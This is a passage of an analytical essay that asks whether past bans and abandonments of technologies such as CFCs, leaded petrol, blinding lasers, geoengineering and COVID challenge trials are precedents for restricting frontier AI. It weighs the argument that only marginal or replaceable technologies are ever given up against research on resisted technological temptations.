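# Whether past technology bans are precedents for restricting economically central technologies

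## The question, the precedents and how to measure a technology's importance

States and firms have several times banned, limited or abandoned a technology that some of them stood to gain from. People who favour limits on the development of artificial intelligence (AI) cite these episodes as restriction precedents, meaning past cases that count as evidence that governments could restrict another technology too. Critics reply that the technologies mattered little or had substitutes that did the same job at about the same price, and that neither will be true of frontier AI, the most capable general AI models at a given time. The historical part of this dispute depends on how much the states and firms gave up.

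In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Matthijs Maas argues that the record of restraint is imperfect, but better than the parties' interests would predict and better than many people expected at the time. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make the objection bluntly in *The future of AI is already written*, an essay from Mechanize, a company that wants to automate whole jobs. They argue that restraint is easy where a substitute works about as well for nearly the same money, but that AI will raise productivity in almost every kind of work, so a country that goes without it will fall behind.

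Four precedents come up most often.

- **Biological weapons.** The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of germs and toxins as weapons. The United States, which had renounced its own programme in 1969, joined it along with Britain and the Soviet Union, which secretly kept its programme going.
- **Blinding lasers.** In 1995 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on especially cruel or indiscriminate arms, agreed a protocol against laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. It took force in 1998, before any army had brought such weapons into wide use.
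- **Supersonic airliners.** The US Congress stopped paying for the country's planned supersonic airliner in 1971, and in 1973 US regulators banned civil supersonic flight over land. Britain and France flew their own, Concorde, mainly on ocean routes until 2003.
- **CFCs.** Chlorofluorocarbons, once common in refrigerators, spray cans and foams, destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987 governments agreed to halve them by 1998, and in 1990 and 1992 they turned the cut into a full ban.

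### Marginal and central

A marginal good adds little to output or military power, or its users can replace it at low cost. A central technology is one on which a large share of output, growth or military power depends and which has no close substitute. A good can serve an important need and still be replaceable. Refrigeration was vital to the food supply in 1987, but CFCs were only one way of providing it. Calling CFCs marginal therefore means that users could replace them at low cost, even though people needed refrigeration.

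A substitute is another way to get the same result, and what matters is its cost and quality at the time of the decision. Economists call a technology general-purpose when most of the economy uses it and it makes further inventions possible, as electricity and computing do. Early estimates of such a technology's value are unreliable because much of that value lies in inventions that nobody has made yet.

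Many restrictions limit some uses, forms or quantities of a technology but still allow most of it. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a partial restraint of this kind for AI. States would cap the computation that developers may use to train a model and would gather large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, while people could keep running existing systems. The loss from such a limit is the value that the restricted part would add to what stays allowed. That may be far less than the value of the whole technology, or most of it.

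### Why hindsight misleads

There are no sales figures or battle reports for a technology that was never built. For example, a Soviet committee cancelled OGAS, a plan for an early national computer network, so nobody knows how the network would have affected the Soviet economy. Maas thinks this ignorance biases the historical record, because people remember new weapons and failed treaties but mostly forget unbuilt projects. Later readers who do come across such a project tend to assume that it was never viable, since otherwise the state would have raced to build it.

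He concedes that some of the people who cancelled projects judged them unworkable, too expensive or redundant, and were perhaps right. The argument therefore gives a reason to distrust later judgments that an abandoned technology was worthless, but it is not evidence that the technology was worth much.

A ban can also stimulate the development of substitutes that later make the banned good look replaceable. Dugoua (2021), in *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements*, found evidence of this for CFCs, although it is often said that their replacements were ready before the Montreal Protocol and that the treaty therefore cost little. She counted US patents and scientific articles that mention any of 14 molecules which scientists and industry experts had identified as the best candidates to replace CFCs, and compared them with counts for molecules that had similar industrial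 uses but no connection to ozone. The counts for the substitutes were low and flat before 1987. After the treaty was signed, patents on them rose by about 400 per cent relative to the comparison group. A second method, which weights the comparison molecules to match the substitutes' earlier path, gives a rise of about 135 per cent. The estimates differ widely, but both are large, and the journal version, Dugoua (2025), keeps the conclusion that the treaty stimulated the research.

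Patents on CFC substitutes climbed gradually after the treaty, and the rise became statistically significant only in 1989. Dugoua argues that patents would have jumped at once if firms had already developed the substitutes and were waiting to file until a treaty made them worth selling. Chemists had known the molecules on paper for decades, but firms still had to learn how toxic they were, how they behaved under heat and pressure, and how to make them work in equipment designed for CFCs.

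Patents measure effort, and the problem may have been fairly easy all along despite the burst of effort. Industry also thought it could meet the first target. In 1987, chemical firms lacked a full set of working substitutes but had decent grounds to expect one. That uncertainty is easy to miss when looking back from 1997, by which time the substitutes existed and CFC production had fallen by more than 80 per cent.

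### Four measures

The remedy is to judge each case from the date of the decision, and to ask the same things of all of them.

1. What value was at stake, as people saw it on that date? Forecasts count here even if they later proved wrong, but it matters who made them.
2. Which substitutes were available then, and what did they cost?
3. Who bore the loss? Beneficiaries are the states, firms or groups that gain from a technology and would lose by its restriction. A government that restricts a few firms for the good of its own voters is in a different position from one that gives up an advantage over a rival.
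4. How much did the restriction cover, and how long did it last?

The third question has a stricter version. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which an actor could have expected substantial value from a technology but passed it up because of harms that would not directly affect that actor. Its case studies record how much value the actor gave up. Few restrictions meet this standard, but one that fails it may still be a useful precedent for restrictions that involve less sacrifice.

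### A worked case: leaded petrol

Refiners began adding lead compounds to petrol in the 1920s. Lead raises octane, a fuel's resistance to burning too early in the cylinder, and higher octane allows more powerful engines. Lead is also poisonous, especially to children.

The companies that sold tetraethyl lead, a gasoline additive, described it as enormously valuable. Workers who made it died in 1923 and 1924, and in May 1925 the US Public Health Service held a conference on its safety. Frank Howard, representing the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation, the General Motors and Standard Oil venture that sold the additive, called it an "apparent gift of God" there and suggested that it could carry a car perhaps 50 per cent further on each gallon. A month earlier, Thomas Midgley, who ran the General Motors laboratory that had discovered it, had told a meeting of chemists that no other known material would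 do the same job.

This was untrue, and the companies had reason to know it. Kovarik (2005), in *ETHYL*, found repeated discussion of alternatives in their papers. Midgley had written in 1922 that alcohol and benzene were known to reduce knock. Standard Oil already sold a benzene blend around Baltimore and Washington, and later in 1925 Howard rated such blends equal or superior to leaded petrol at reducing knock. They may have cost more, since a penny's worth of lead was enough to treat a gallon. But a historian who relied on the 1925 testimony would classify leaded petrol as a central technology. Estimates made at the time of a decision avoid hindsight, but people selling the technology can still distort them.

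Better estimates existed by November 1973, when the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered the first general cuts in gasoline lead. EPA (1973) put the cost to the oil industry at up to $75 million, less than a tenth of a cent per gallon. The Arab oil embargo was under way, and refiners argued that doing without lead would use up more scarce crude, according to the text of the later court case in Environmental Law Reporter (1975). The agency estimated the extra crude oil needed at 0.4 per cent in 1980.

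The deepest cut came in 1985, when the agency lowered the limit from 1.10 grams of lead per gallon of leaded petrol to 0.10 grams, with effect from January 1986. In *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline*, Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues (1985) estimated the cost of this change by modelling the US refining industry under each limit, with the same demand for fuel, and taking the difference in costs. They put it at $608 million in 1986, falling to $441 million in 1992 as demand for leaded petrol shrank (both in 1983 dollars). The US economy produced about $3.6 trillion in 1983, so the larger figure is less than 0.02% of national output.

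The figure is so small because every substitute cost only slightly more than lead at the margin. *The Market-based Lead Phasedown* (Newell and Rogers, 2003) puts the real difference in cost at under 2 cents a gallon. Drivers saw a gap of 7 cents at the pump, which the EPA attributed mainly to marketing. Other additives supplied about a third of the octane that refiners lost in the final phase. Isomerisation, a process that rearranges fuel molecules into higher-octane forms, supplied around 40 per cent, and other refinery processes supplied most of the rest. Here too, the restriction encouraged the use of substitutes, with refineries adopting isomerisation much more readily as the limits tightened, according to research by Kerr and Newell that the paper summarises.

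The loss was small for the country as a whole but heavy for a few groups. Four companies made the lead additive in the United States in 1974, and the availability of substitutes did not protect their lead businesses. Small refineries, which were about 60 per cent of all refineries, often lacked the equipment to raise octane in other ways, and many of the smallest closed under the combined pressure of the lead rules and other market changes. The additive makers and small refineries opposed the cuts to the end. Several large refiners changed sides because they had already paid for new equipment and found that strict rules hurt their competitors more than themselves. Argonne National Laboratory's *Effects on minority and low-income households of the EPA proposal* found comparatively high costs for low-income car owners, who owned a disproportionate share of the cars that needed leaded fuel.

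Schwartz and colleagues expected the benefits of the American lead rules to exceed the costs by more than $1 billion a year from 1986, even without counting the disputed effects of lead on blood pressure. The harm and most of the relief fell within the same country, so the government had to give up little for the sake of outsiders. By AI Impacts' strict standard, the rules hardly count as a case of resisting temptation.

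The end of leaded petrol was a phase-out, a planned and gradual end to a technology already in use. In the United States, it took just over 22 years from the first order to the 1996 ban, which covered road vehicles but still allowed leaded fuel in piston aircraft. UN News' *End of leaded fuel use a 'milestone for multilateralism'* describes the worldwide campaign, which took until 2021 to end the sale of leaded petrol for cars.

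The limits on refiners caused only part of the fall in lead use, about 36 per cent of it between 1979 and 1988 according to an estimate cited by Newell and Rogers. Much of the rest came from the scrapping of old cars, since new models from 1975 on had catalytic converters, which lead destroys, and so needed unleaded fuel. In the early 1980s the additive makers concluded that lead would disappear anyway and needed no further rules. But its use was falling more slowly than forecast. EPA (1985) raised its estimate of lead use in 1988 by 67 per cent over the figure it had published three years before, partly because many drivers were putting leaded fuel into cars built for unleaded.

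Leaded petrol was therefore a marginal good by 1973, on the cost estimates of the time, whatever its makers had said in 1925. The choice of date still matters a great deal. Virtually all the lead had gone from petrol by 1996, so anyone who dates the decision to that year will find a ban on something almost nobody used.

There are three views on the harder cases. Barnett and colleagues argue that societies renounce only what is marginal or replaceable, and can at most delay or regulate a technology that offers large and quick advantages. Maas and others who study abandoned technologies respond that states and firms have often held back from technologies they had good reason to think valuable. The third view underlies a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025). On this view, states need to give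 up only the work leading to superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people at essentially all mental tasks) and can keep AI for medicine and other specific applications.

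## The view that only marginal or replaceable technologies are ever given up

Barnett and colleagues argue that societies give up only marginal or replaceable technologies. They have a commercial interest in the question, since they run Mechanize, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to join and speed up automation. They gain if readers come to think automation is unavoidable, which is a reason to check each step of their argument.

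### The Mechanize argument

Barnett and colleagues begin with inventions that several people made independently. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult found the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886, on opposite sides of the Atlantic. Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle ran their first jet engines about a month apart in 1937, and in 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly the same telephone on the same day. Societies without contact also developed the same things. When the Aztecs and the Spaniards met in 1519, both had irrigation, currency and standing armies. Barnett and colleagues conclude that inventions arrive soon after their prerequisites do, whoever makes them. They estimate that the computing power needed to train GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained the model in 2022.

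This is good evidence that one inventor or company changes little by holding back, but weaker evidence about bans, because no government was trying to stop Hall, Whittle or Bell.

So they turn to technologies that governments did try to restrict. They think nuclear power was easy to restrain because people could burn coal, oil or gas instead, or build dams. They say the "true test" is a technology that does something nothing else can. Their main example is nuclear weapons, which are so much more powerful than conventional ones that many countries built and stockpiled them despite international efforts to limit their spread. They also cite failed restrictions in other fields. Catholic monarchies licensed and censored the printing press but could not hold back Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, and smugglers took the designs abroad.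 In the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition, and its restrictions collapsed within five years.

Human cloning is the exception they take most seriously, since it has no obvious substitute and nobody has developed it. They answer that cloning is too slow to matter. Even a fully developed method would need many decades, perhaps centuries, to give a country a meaningful advantage, and cloning has been feasible for only about one human generation. Its absence so far is therefore weak evidence about technologies with immediate benefits. They conclude that when a technology's advantages are quick and overwhelming, states may manage to delay it or regulate its use, but they will not forgo it.

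They also reject a compromise in which firms build AI that assists workers but never replaces them. A cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be in the room, whereas a manufacturer could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms at once. If that is right, a country that allowed only assistive AI would still give up a great deal, because assistive AI is a poor substitute for full automation.

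The historical failures do not show whether a state would refrain from using a valuable technology itself. Britain kept using its own machines, the American government kept using its own encryption, and Catholic rulers had printers working for them. These governments wanted to control who else used a technology, or what for, and none of them was trying to do without it. Their failures are evidence about enforcement, and anyone drafting a treaty on AI should expect similar smuggling and evasion. Nuclear weapons are a closer precedent, because each capable state had to decide whether to build them.

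### Electricity in 1880

Supporters of a pause in AI development often say that they favour technology and economic growth in general and are making a single exception. Barnett took the argument further in 2026 by replying that this exception will become less credible as AI accounts for more of the growth. Simple growth models predict that AI able to replace human labour would raise the rate of economic growth tenfold or more, and AI would then produce most new inventions and most improvements in living standards. He argues that pausing AI today would be like pausing electricity in 1880. Electricity was one technology among many, but most of the others came to depend on it.

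Because of its date, Barnett's comparison fits poorly with the claim that states cannot give up such technologies. In 1880 electricity ran the telegraph and a few arc lamps, while gas and steam did most of the work that electric power later took over. Thomas Edison did not open his first central power station in New York until 1882. An official who judged electric power in 1880 by its output and its substitutes would have called it marginal. By the reasoning of the Mechanize essay, a ban would then have been easy, though it would also have been a terrible mistake. The comparison is an argument that a pause would sacrifice very large benefits, and it leaves open whether governments could impose one.

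The main difference between electricity in 1880 and AI today is in people's expectations. Few people foresaw what electricity would do, whereas governments and investors already expect enormous gains from AI. If states base their decisions on such expectations, they may refuse to give up a technology long before their economies depend on it.

### Why competition would produce the pattern

Military–economic adaptationism, a mechanism the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed in 2015, could explain why states would give up only marginal or replaceable technologies. If some societies adopt a technology that makes them richer or stronger and others refuse it, the adopters can conquer the others or outcompete them in trade. Some of the societies that refused disappear, and others copy their rivals to survive. Eventually nearly every remaining society uses the technology, even if most people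 would have preferred a world without it.

Dafoe's mechanism still leaves people with choices. He argued that accounts stressing human decisions and accounts stressing the pressure of technology can both be right, depending mainly on the scale considered. A parliament can reject a technology for a decade or two even if competition over centuries favours the states that accept it. A short list of individual acts of restraint would therefore not refute his mechanism.

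The mechanism also requires a rival that adopts the technology. Barnett and colleagues assume that the rest of the world goes ahead with AI when they warn that a country without it would fall behind. If every state able to build a technology accepted and kept to the same limit, none would lose ground to the others. But competition would then strain the agreement, because a state gains more by cheating when the technology is worth more. Competition makes it very hard for one country to give up a central technology alone. Whether a group of countries could do so together depends largely on whether they can detect cheating.

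### Weapons that states refuse to ban

Military officers and lawyers held a version of this view long before anyone applied it to AI. At the Hague peace conference of 1899, the American naval officer Alfred Mahan observed that people had always called new weapons barbarous and that armed forces had eventually adopted them. In 1928 the scholar M. W. Royse turned the observation into a rule, arguing that states restrict a weapon roughly in inverse proportion to its effectiveness. The Hague conferences had condemned expanding bullets, which he considered inefficient, and free balloons, which he considered useless, but not high-explosive shells, mines or torpedoes.

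Sean Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, also thinks effectiveness may be the most important influence on whether states will accept limits. He pays special attention to weapons that can reach enemies no other weapon can. Flame weapons, for example, can reach soldiers inside fortifications, and states have agreed not to use them near concentrations of civilians but have not agreed to stop using them on troops. Weapons that threaten the existing military order have also almost always reached the battlefield. The medieval Church banned the crossbow, probably to protect the mounted nobility, but the ban never worked. Twentieth-century attempts to ban submarines, which endangered British naval supremacy, also failed.

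In *The Killer Robots Are Here*, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2015) reviewed attempts to ban nine kinds of weapon or warfare and identified eight traits that seem to make a ban more likely to succeed. Most of the failed bans concerned weapons that were extremely effective and had no substitute at the time. Barnett and colleagues make a similar claim about technology in general.

Later that year, Crootof combined her list with Watts's into twelve conditions in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (2015). She was answering campaigners who had offered the laser ban as a model for banning autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. The table lists the conditions, with her assessment of autonomous weapons drawn from both works.

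| A ban is more likely to succeed if | Autonomous weapons in 2015 |
|---|---|
| the weapon is ineffective | Against a ban: they work where people could not survive or could not react in time |
| other means can achieve the same military aim | Against: for many tasks there are none |
| the weapon resembles familiar ones and its effects are well understood | Against: no other weapon acts so independently |
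| earlier rules cover it or similar weapons | Little help: no directly relevant rules exist |
| it is unlikely to disrupt armies or societies | Against: it could disrupt both |
| armed forces have not yet adopted it | Against: several already use such systems |
| it causes needless injury, given current medical care | Little help: a robot's bullet wounds like any other |
| it is inherently indiscriminate | Little help: armies can direct it at lawful targets |
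| it alarms the public and attracts campaigners | For: a strong international campaign exists |
| enough states want rules | Against: most states that develop or use it are uninterested or opposed |
| the ban is clear and narrow | Against: states do not agree on a definition |
| others can identify violations | Against: outsiders cannot see how autonomous a system is |

Only the campaign favours a ban. Watts (2016), in *Autonomous weapons*, found a more mixed picture but also thought that states were unlikely to agree on specific rules soon. He gave particular weight to uncertainty about how effective the weapons would be. That is hard to reconcile with Royse's rule, under which a weapon of unproven value should be easier to give up. States may prefer to keep a weapon available until they know its value. In his earlier article, however, Watts records exceptions, in which states accepted early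 limits on aerial bombardment, chemical weapons and biological weapons.

Crootof's list supports a more modest claim than the one in the Mechanize essay. Value and substitutes are two or three of its twelve conditions, and the others include public disgust, a clear definition and the means to catch violators. A valuable weapon could in principle meet enough of these for a ban to work, and a nearly useless one could meet too few. Crootof does not say how much each condition matters, and this would be hard to work out from eight traits and nine cases. The blinding laser, for example, met so many conditions that its ban cannot show which of them mattered.

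The lawyers Watts and Crootof both think that law can restrict effective weapons. Watts describes widely deployed weapons as hard, but not impossible, to prohibit, and both lawyers expect states to accept limits on some weapons that those states refuse to ban.

### Could any case count against it?

The two lawyers disagree about whether the ban on chemical weapons fits Royse's rule. Crootof says that the weapons have proved useful in many situations and that the ban is still among the most effective in existence, so she considers it an exception. Watts says the First World War showed that chemical weapons could not win a war, so he counts the ban as evidence for the rule. Their disagreement exposes a weakness in the approach, because if scholars can decide how useful a weapon was after learning that states gave it up, every successful ban will seem to confirm that states give up only useless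 weapons.

Luke Drago makes this charge against the Mechanize essay in *Technocalvinism*. He too has a commercial interest in the answer, because he co-founded Workshop Labs, which is developing AI models that serve individual users. He reads the essay as treating anything that people could have built but did not as unimportant, with no evidence except that they did not build it. He also points out that the essay starts with a claim about technology in general and later narrows it to technologies with overwhelming advantages.

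The charge is partly fair. Narrowing a claim is not a fault in itself, and Barnett and colleagues offer criteria that someone could apply in advance. Coal and gas plants existed before anyone campaigned against reactors, so calling nuclear power replaceable does not depend on hindsight. Their argument about cloning is weaker, because they give no calculation to support their view that its benefits would take decades or centuries to arrive. They also do not say how quick or how large an advantage must be before restraint becomes impossible, so they could explain away the next counterexample too.

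Some of Drago's counterexamples are weaker than others. The peoples of Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but built no carts or barrows, although the Maya had paved roads, one of them more than sixty miles long. This shows that a useful technology can go unused for centuries, but not that anybody decided against it. Drago also notes that many societies never formed states because they did not face the competition that produces them, which is what one would expect from Dafoe's mechanism.

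His example of renewable energy is more damaging. Governments subsidised it when it could not compete with fossil fuels, and it can now compete on cost. A technology that has no substitute today may therefore have a good one in twenty years because governments paid for it. Dugoua's evidence on CFCs also suggests this. A government that wants to restrict a technology can first work on developing a substitute, whereas Barnett and colleagues treat the lack of one as a fixed obstacle.

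Drago also argues that people who truly thought automation inevitable would not need to recruit engineers to bring it about. This is a poor objection, because Barnett and colleagues say the remaining choice is whether to speed up automation, and people can consistently try to speed up something they think will happen anyway.

The thesis would be testable if its defenders made a prediction in advance. Researchers could take a large sample of technologies, including ones that states adopted, and use documents written before each decision to record the expected gain, how long it would take to arrive, and the cost of the best substitute. Suppose the threshold were an expected gain of 1 per cent of national output, or a decisive military advantage, within ten years and with no substitute at less than twice the cost. The thesis then implies that no state able to build a technology above that threshold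 will go without it for, say, twenty years. One well-documented case of a state doing so would refute this. Testing a looser version, that restraint becomes rarer as the stakes rise, would require comparing rates of restraint across the whole sample.

The numbers here are only illustrations, but someone has to choose numbers before looking at the results. The raters could not rely on the sellers' own estimates, as was the case with leaded petrol.

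Barnett and colleagues argue that one generation without cloning does not count against their view, because the benefits of cloning are slow to arrive. They expect the benefits of AI to arrive quickly, so they could not use the same argument if the leading states effectively limited AI for twenty years.

### Never, not for long, or only later

People who say restraint does not work may mean that states never restrict a valuable technology, that such restrictions never last, or that restrictions only delay the outcome. These claims need different evidence.

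A single counterexample would refute the view that only marginal or replaceable technologies are ever given up. Anti-personnel landmines may be one, since many armies had deployed them in great numbers before a 1997 treaty banned them. Crootof treats the treaty as a possible exception to Royse's rule, although some scholars think the mines were already losing their military value. The United States, Russia and China, which had invested most heavily in the mines, did not join the treaty.

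The landmine treaty is weaker evidence that bans last. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, all neighbours of Russia, gave notice that they would leave it. In 1899 states agreed to a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons. France, Germany, Japan and Russia did not ratify its 1907 renewal, and the ban did not significantly restrain bombing in later wars. These cases show that restrictions can fail once a weapon improves or a threat grows. Anyone who claims that restrictions never last has to say how long counts as lasting, because any restriction still in force might collapse next year.

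Barnett and colleagues hold that restricting a technology only delays it. This is the hardest of the three claims to refute, since a ban that has held for fifty years may still prove to be a delay. Those who make this claim also concede the most to supporters of limits on AI. Scher and colleagues wrote their draft treaty to prevent the *premature* creation of superintelligence, and a delay would serve that purpose if it gave researchers enough time to learn to control such systems. In that case, the length of the delay matters more than whether it ends, and Barnett and colleagues do not estimate how long it could be.

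## The view that valuable technologies have often been restrained

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, the research group behind the project on resisted temptations, argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that people routinely slow valuable technologies out of concern for safety or ethics, and that the economic pressure to develop them is weaker than most people suppose. Her examples include fracking, nuclear energy, genetically modified food, large parts of medical research, and the genetic engineering of people. She thinks genetically engineering people would make countries more competitive, yet hardly any country pursues it, even without an explicit agreement not to. Barnett and colleagues could give the same answer here as for cloning, that the benefits would take a generation or more to arrive.

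A vaccine against strep A, a bacterium that causes throat infections and can damage the heart, would clearly be valuable, yet the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of such vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s. Grace puts the deaths from strep A at 500,000 a year worldwide. That figure is an upper limit on the yearly deaths the ban could have caused, since nobody knows whether the trials would have produced a working vaccine, and the ban did not bind other countries.

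Grace also cites penicillin. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of a mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone. Nobody was trying to hold penicillin back, so it is not a precedent for restriction. Grace argues that if minor obstacles can delay such a valuable drug for eleven years, the economic forces behind it cannot have been overwhelming. However, the later history favours the view that valuable technologies are hard to restrain, because the pressure was weak only while few people knew the drug's value. Scientists at Oxford showed in 1940 that penicillin cured infected mice, and by 1944 Britain and the United States were mass-producing it.

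Grace suspects that people who think about AI treat any economic incentive as unlimited, when real incentives are finite. Her colleagues tried to measure some of them.

### The AI Impacts cases

Researchers at AI Impacts collected candidate technologies by brainstorming, asking other people and searching related writing, then chose promising ones to investigate. Jeffrey Heninger completed three case studies, on geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials. Korzekwa (2023) drew lessons from them in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, which the group later retitled *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, but warned that some of his conclusions were very speculative.

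The group's list, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, gives a value for each case. It values geoengineering at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century, and challenge trials for COVID-19 at a one-time $1 trillion to $10 trillion plus 100,000 to 1 million lives. It values nuclear power at a few billion dollars a year in the countries that limited it. Researchers who look for promising examples of restraint will find some, so these cases can show that restraint is possible but not how common it is.

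### Geoengineering

Geoengineering means deliberately changing the climate on a large scale to counteract global warming. In *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), Heninger studied the most discussed method, stratospheric aerosol injection, in which aircraft would release particles high in the atmosphere to reflect some sunlight into space. He estimated the direct cost at $1 billion to $10 billion a year. Side effects such as lower output from solar panels might cost up to about $100 billion more. The benefits would still be many times the costs, yet no country has tried it.

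Before 2006 scientists treated geoengineering as taboo and published only one or two papers on it a year. Paul Crutzen, a Nobel-winning atmospheric chemist, broke the taboo that year, and by 2009 scientists were publishing more than 50 a year. Researchers attempted two outdoor experiments between 2010 and early 2023, but neither took place. Heninger gives two main reasons. Most climate scientists opposed geoengineering, so public agencies rarely funded research on it. Environmental groups, sometimes together with indigenous groups, also campaigned against individual experiments. Governments in turn were unwilling to use a method that nobody had tested outdoors. Korzekwa notes that opponents objected to experiments because nobody had shown the method to be safe, even though their opposition had prevented the experiments that could have provided evidence.

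A climate scientist interviewed in O'Callaghan (2026), *'It's extremely controversial'*, said the taboo came from a fear that geoengineering would discourage countries from cutting emissions. Critics also say that the world has no body to govern it. Heninger doubts that these two worries explain why geoengineering has not been deployed, because large countries often pursue their own interests where international law is unclear.

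The estimate of trillions has two weaknesses. First, it depends on sunlight reflection working without serious side effects. Heninger thinks the risks are much smaller than those of continued warming, but Gruener (2026) writes in *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question* that after six decades of papers, nobody can say whether the world could ever use it responsibly. Second, a Royal Society report quoted in CleanTechnica's *Royal Society Report Geoengineering Is a Really Bad Idea* (2025) found robust evidence that globally coordinated use could lower temperatures, but one country acting alone might get a worse result.

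The estimate is also for the middle of the century, so by 2023 countries had given up far less than trillions of dollars a year. Particles would cool the planet within months or years, so a government loses little by waiting until warming does more damage. Korzekwa is therefore not surprised that nobody has used the method yet, and thinks that only the lack of research needs a special explanation.

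The opposition to research has since weakened. In October 2026 more than 250 people attended a three-day summit on climate intervention in Reykjavik, according to Heatmap's *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026). Only a few years earlier, hundreds of researchers had signed an appeal to end public funding for research on solar geoengineering. The British research agency ARIA now has a £56.8 million programme on climate cooling, although it acknowledges in *Who decides?* (2026) that there is still no agreement on who would decide whether to use such methods or who would control them. Lazard's *Planetary Power* (2026) finds that states and companies increasingly pursue geoengineering for strategic advantage.

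Reflective's *SAI Research Roadmap*, the plan that Gruener was introducing, sets out three phases of research before any monitored cooling. The second phase includes small outdoor experiments, and the third tests how particles spread around the globe. The three phases together would cost roughly $370 million to $1.4 billion. That is less than many estimates for one year of deployment, so cost alone does not explain why governments left the research undone for so long.

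Interest revived as the goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C slipped out of reach. This fits the looser version of the first view, that restraint becomes rarer as the stakes rise. But a fairly small group of scientists and campaigners had delayed the research for decades, even though many people already knew how valuable it might be.

### Human challenge trials

In an ordinary vaccine trial, researchers give some people the vaccine and others a placebo, then wait for enough of them to catch the disease. In a human challenge trial, they deliberately infect volunteers, so they need far fewer people and much less time. Nobody ran a challenge trial for COVID-19 until regulators had approved several vaccines on the evidence of ordinary trials.

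The size of the loss depends on how much time challenge trials would have saved. A study described in the Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* estimated that they would have brought licensing forward by one to eight months, saving between 720,000 years of life (for one month) and 5,760,000 (for eight). If each person who died of COVID-19 lost about ten years of life, this would mean roughly 70,000 to 580,000 deaths prevented, which overlaps only with the lower part of the AI Impacts range.

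The larger figures may be too high. According to Asterisk's *From Warp Speed to 100 Days*, the 326 days that Pfizer and BioNTech took were close to the best possible under the constraints they faced, and in March 2020 most experts had thought even 18 months optimistic. Challenge trials also take time to prepare, because researchers have to produce a suitable stock of the virus and find a dose that reliably infects people without making them very ill. A British team that ran one infected its first volunteers about a year after the pandemic began. Some of that year was spent on ethical debate, so a determined government could have moved faster, but to save eight months it would have had to be ready almost at once.

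The ethical objection was that doctors would be giving healthy people a new and sometimes fatal disease. A review of earlier challenge trials, reported in Reason's *It's OK To Let People Take Risks for Medical Science*, found serious adverse events in 24 volunteers, or 0.2 per cent, and no deaths. But those trials included infections such as norovirus and malaria, which doctors understood far better than they did COVID-19 in 2020. Challenge trials are unusual even for familiar diseases. PharmaVoice reports that about 30 begin each year, 2 per cent of all trials for infectious diseases.

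The restriction applied to challenge trials, which are one way of testing vaccines, and not to the vaccines themselves. Ordinary trials could replace them but took longer. A few months mattered enormously in 2020, so challenge trials may have been very valuable despite the substitute.

### How the restraint worked

Korzekwa attributes much of this restraint to how people assign blame. In the United States, institutional review boards must approve research on people. A board that approves a harmful study will face criticism, but one that approves a successful study gets little credit. Nobody blames a board for deaths that a study it rejected might have prevented. Board members therefore have little reason to consider a study's benefits, however large. Korzekwa thinks the same is true of other regulators.

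Professional norms make these decisions hard to ignore. Korzekwa supposes that if Pfizer had infected volunteers without permission, it would have lost its standing among doctors and perhaps gone out of business. A firm that weighs only the fine against the profit would underestimate how much it could lose by breaking such a rule.

Restrictions can also keep a technology expensive and unproven. Producers usually learn to make things more cheaply as they make more of them, and Korzekwa thinks limits on building nuclear plants slowed this learning. Critics can then cite the high cost as a reason not to build more plants. Barnett and colleagues attribute past restraint to the technologies' weaknesses, but earlier restraint may have caused some of those weaknesses.

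### The 160 candidate cases

Matthijs Maas has searched much more widely, compiling about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, though he says many need much more analysis. The examples in his Verfassungsblog essay include Edward Teller's unbuilt design for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, and radiological "death dust" weapons, which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union abandoned. In England, investors avoided mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

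Maas thinks the real number may be higher, because he can count only publicly documented cases. A government that considers a secret weapon and then abandons it may leave no record.

The list may also include cases that do not belong on it. Gietelink Oldenziel, replying to Maas online, asked how many of the technologies had simply failed for technical, economic or military reasons. His example was electric cars, which were as popular as petrol cars in the United States in the 1900s. Maas attributes their decline to drivers who came to see petrol cars as more masculine and wanted to go touring. Gietelink Oldenziel thinks inadequate batteries are a far more likely cause, noting that the energy batteries store for their size or weight rose about fivefold between 1990 and 2020 alone. The two explanations overlap, since a short range made electric cars unsuitable for touring. But if better batteries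 would have kept electric cars in use, their decline was an ordinary commercial failure.

The same doubt applies to other entries. The United States gave up Project Westford, a belt of copper needles in orbit that reflected radio signals, when communications satellites were taking over the job. Maas names cost as one reason for the end of nuclear-powered aircraft. He finds genuine concern about risk, treaties, reputation or public pressure in only a few cases. The length of the list is weak evidence that restraint is common until researchers have checked how many of the 160 cases involved someone who expected the technology to be valuable and held back anyway.

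### Value to society and value that an actor can capture

A technology can be worth trillions of dollars to the world but very little to anyone able to build it. An actor's temptation to build it depends on how much of that value the actor would keep. Korzekwa calls uncertainty about that amount the biggest reason to doubt that the three cases show strong resistance to temptation. He cannot tell whether the temptation was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion.

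For geoengineering, Heninger worked through the possible actors one at a time.

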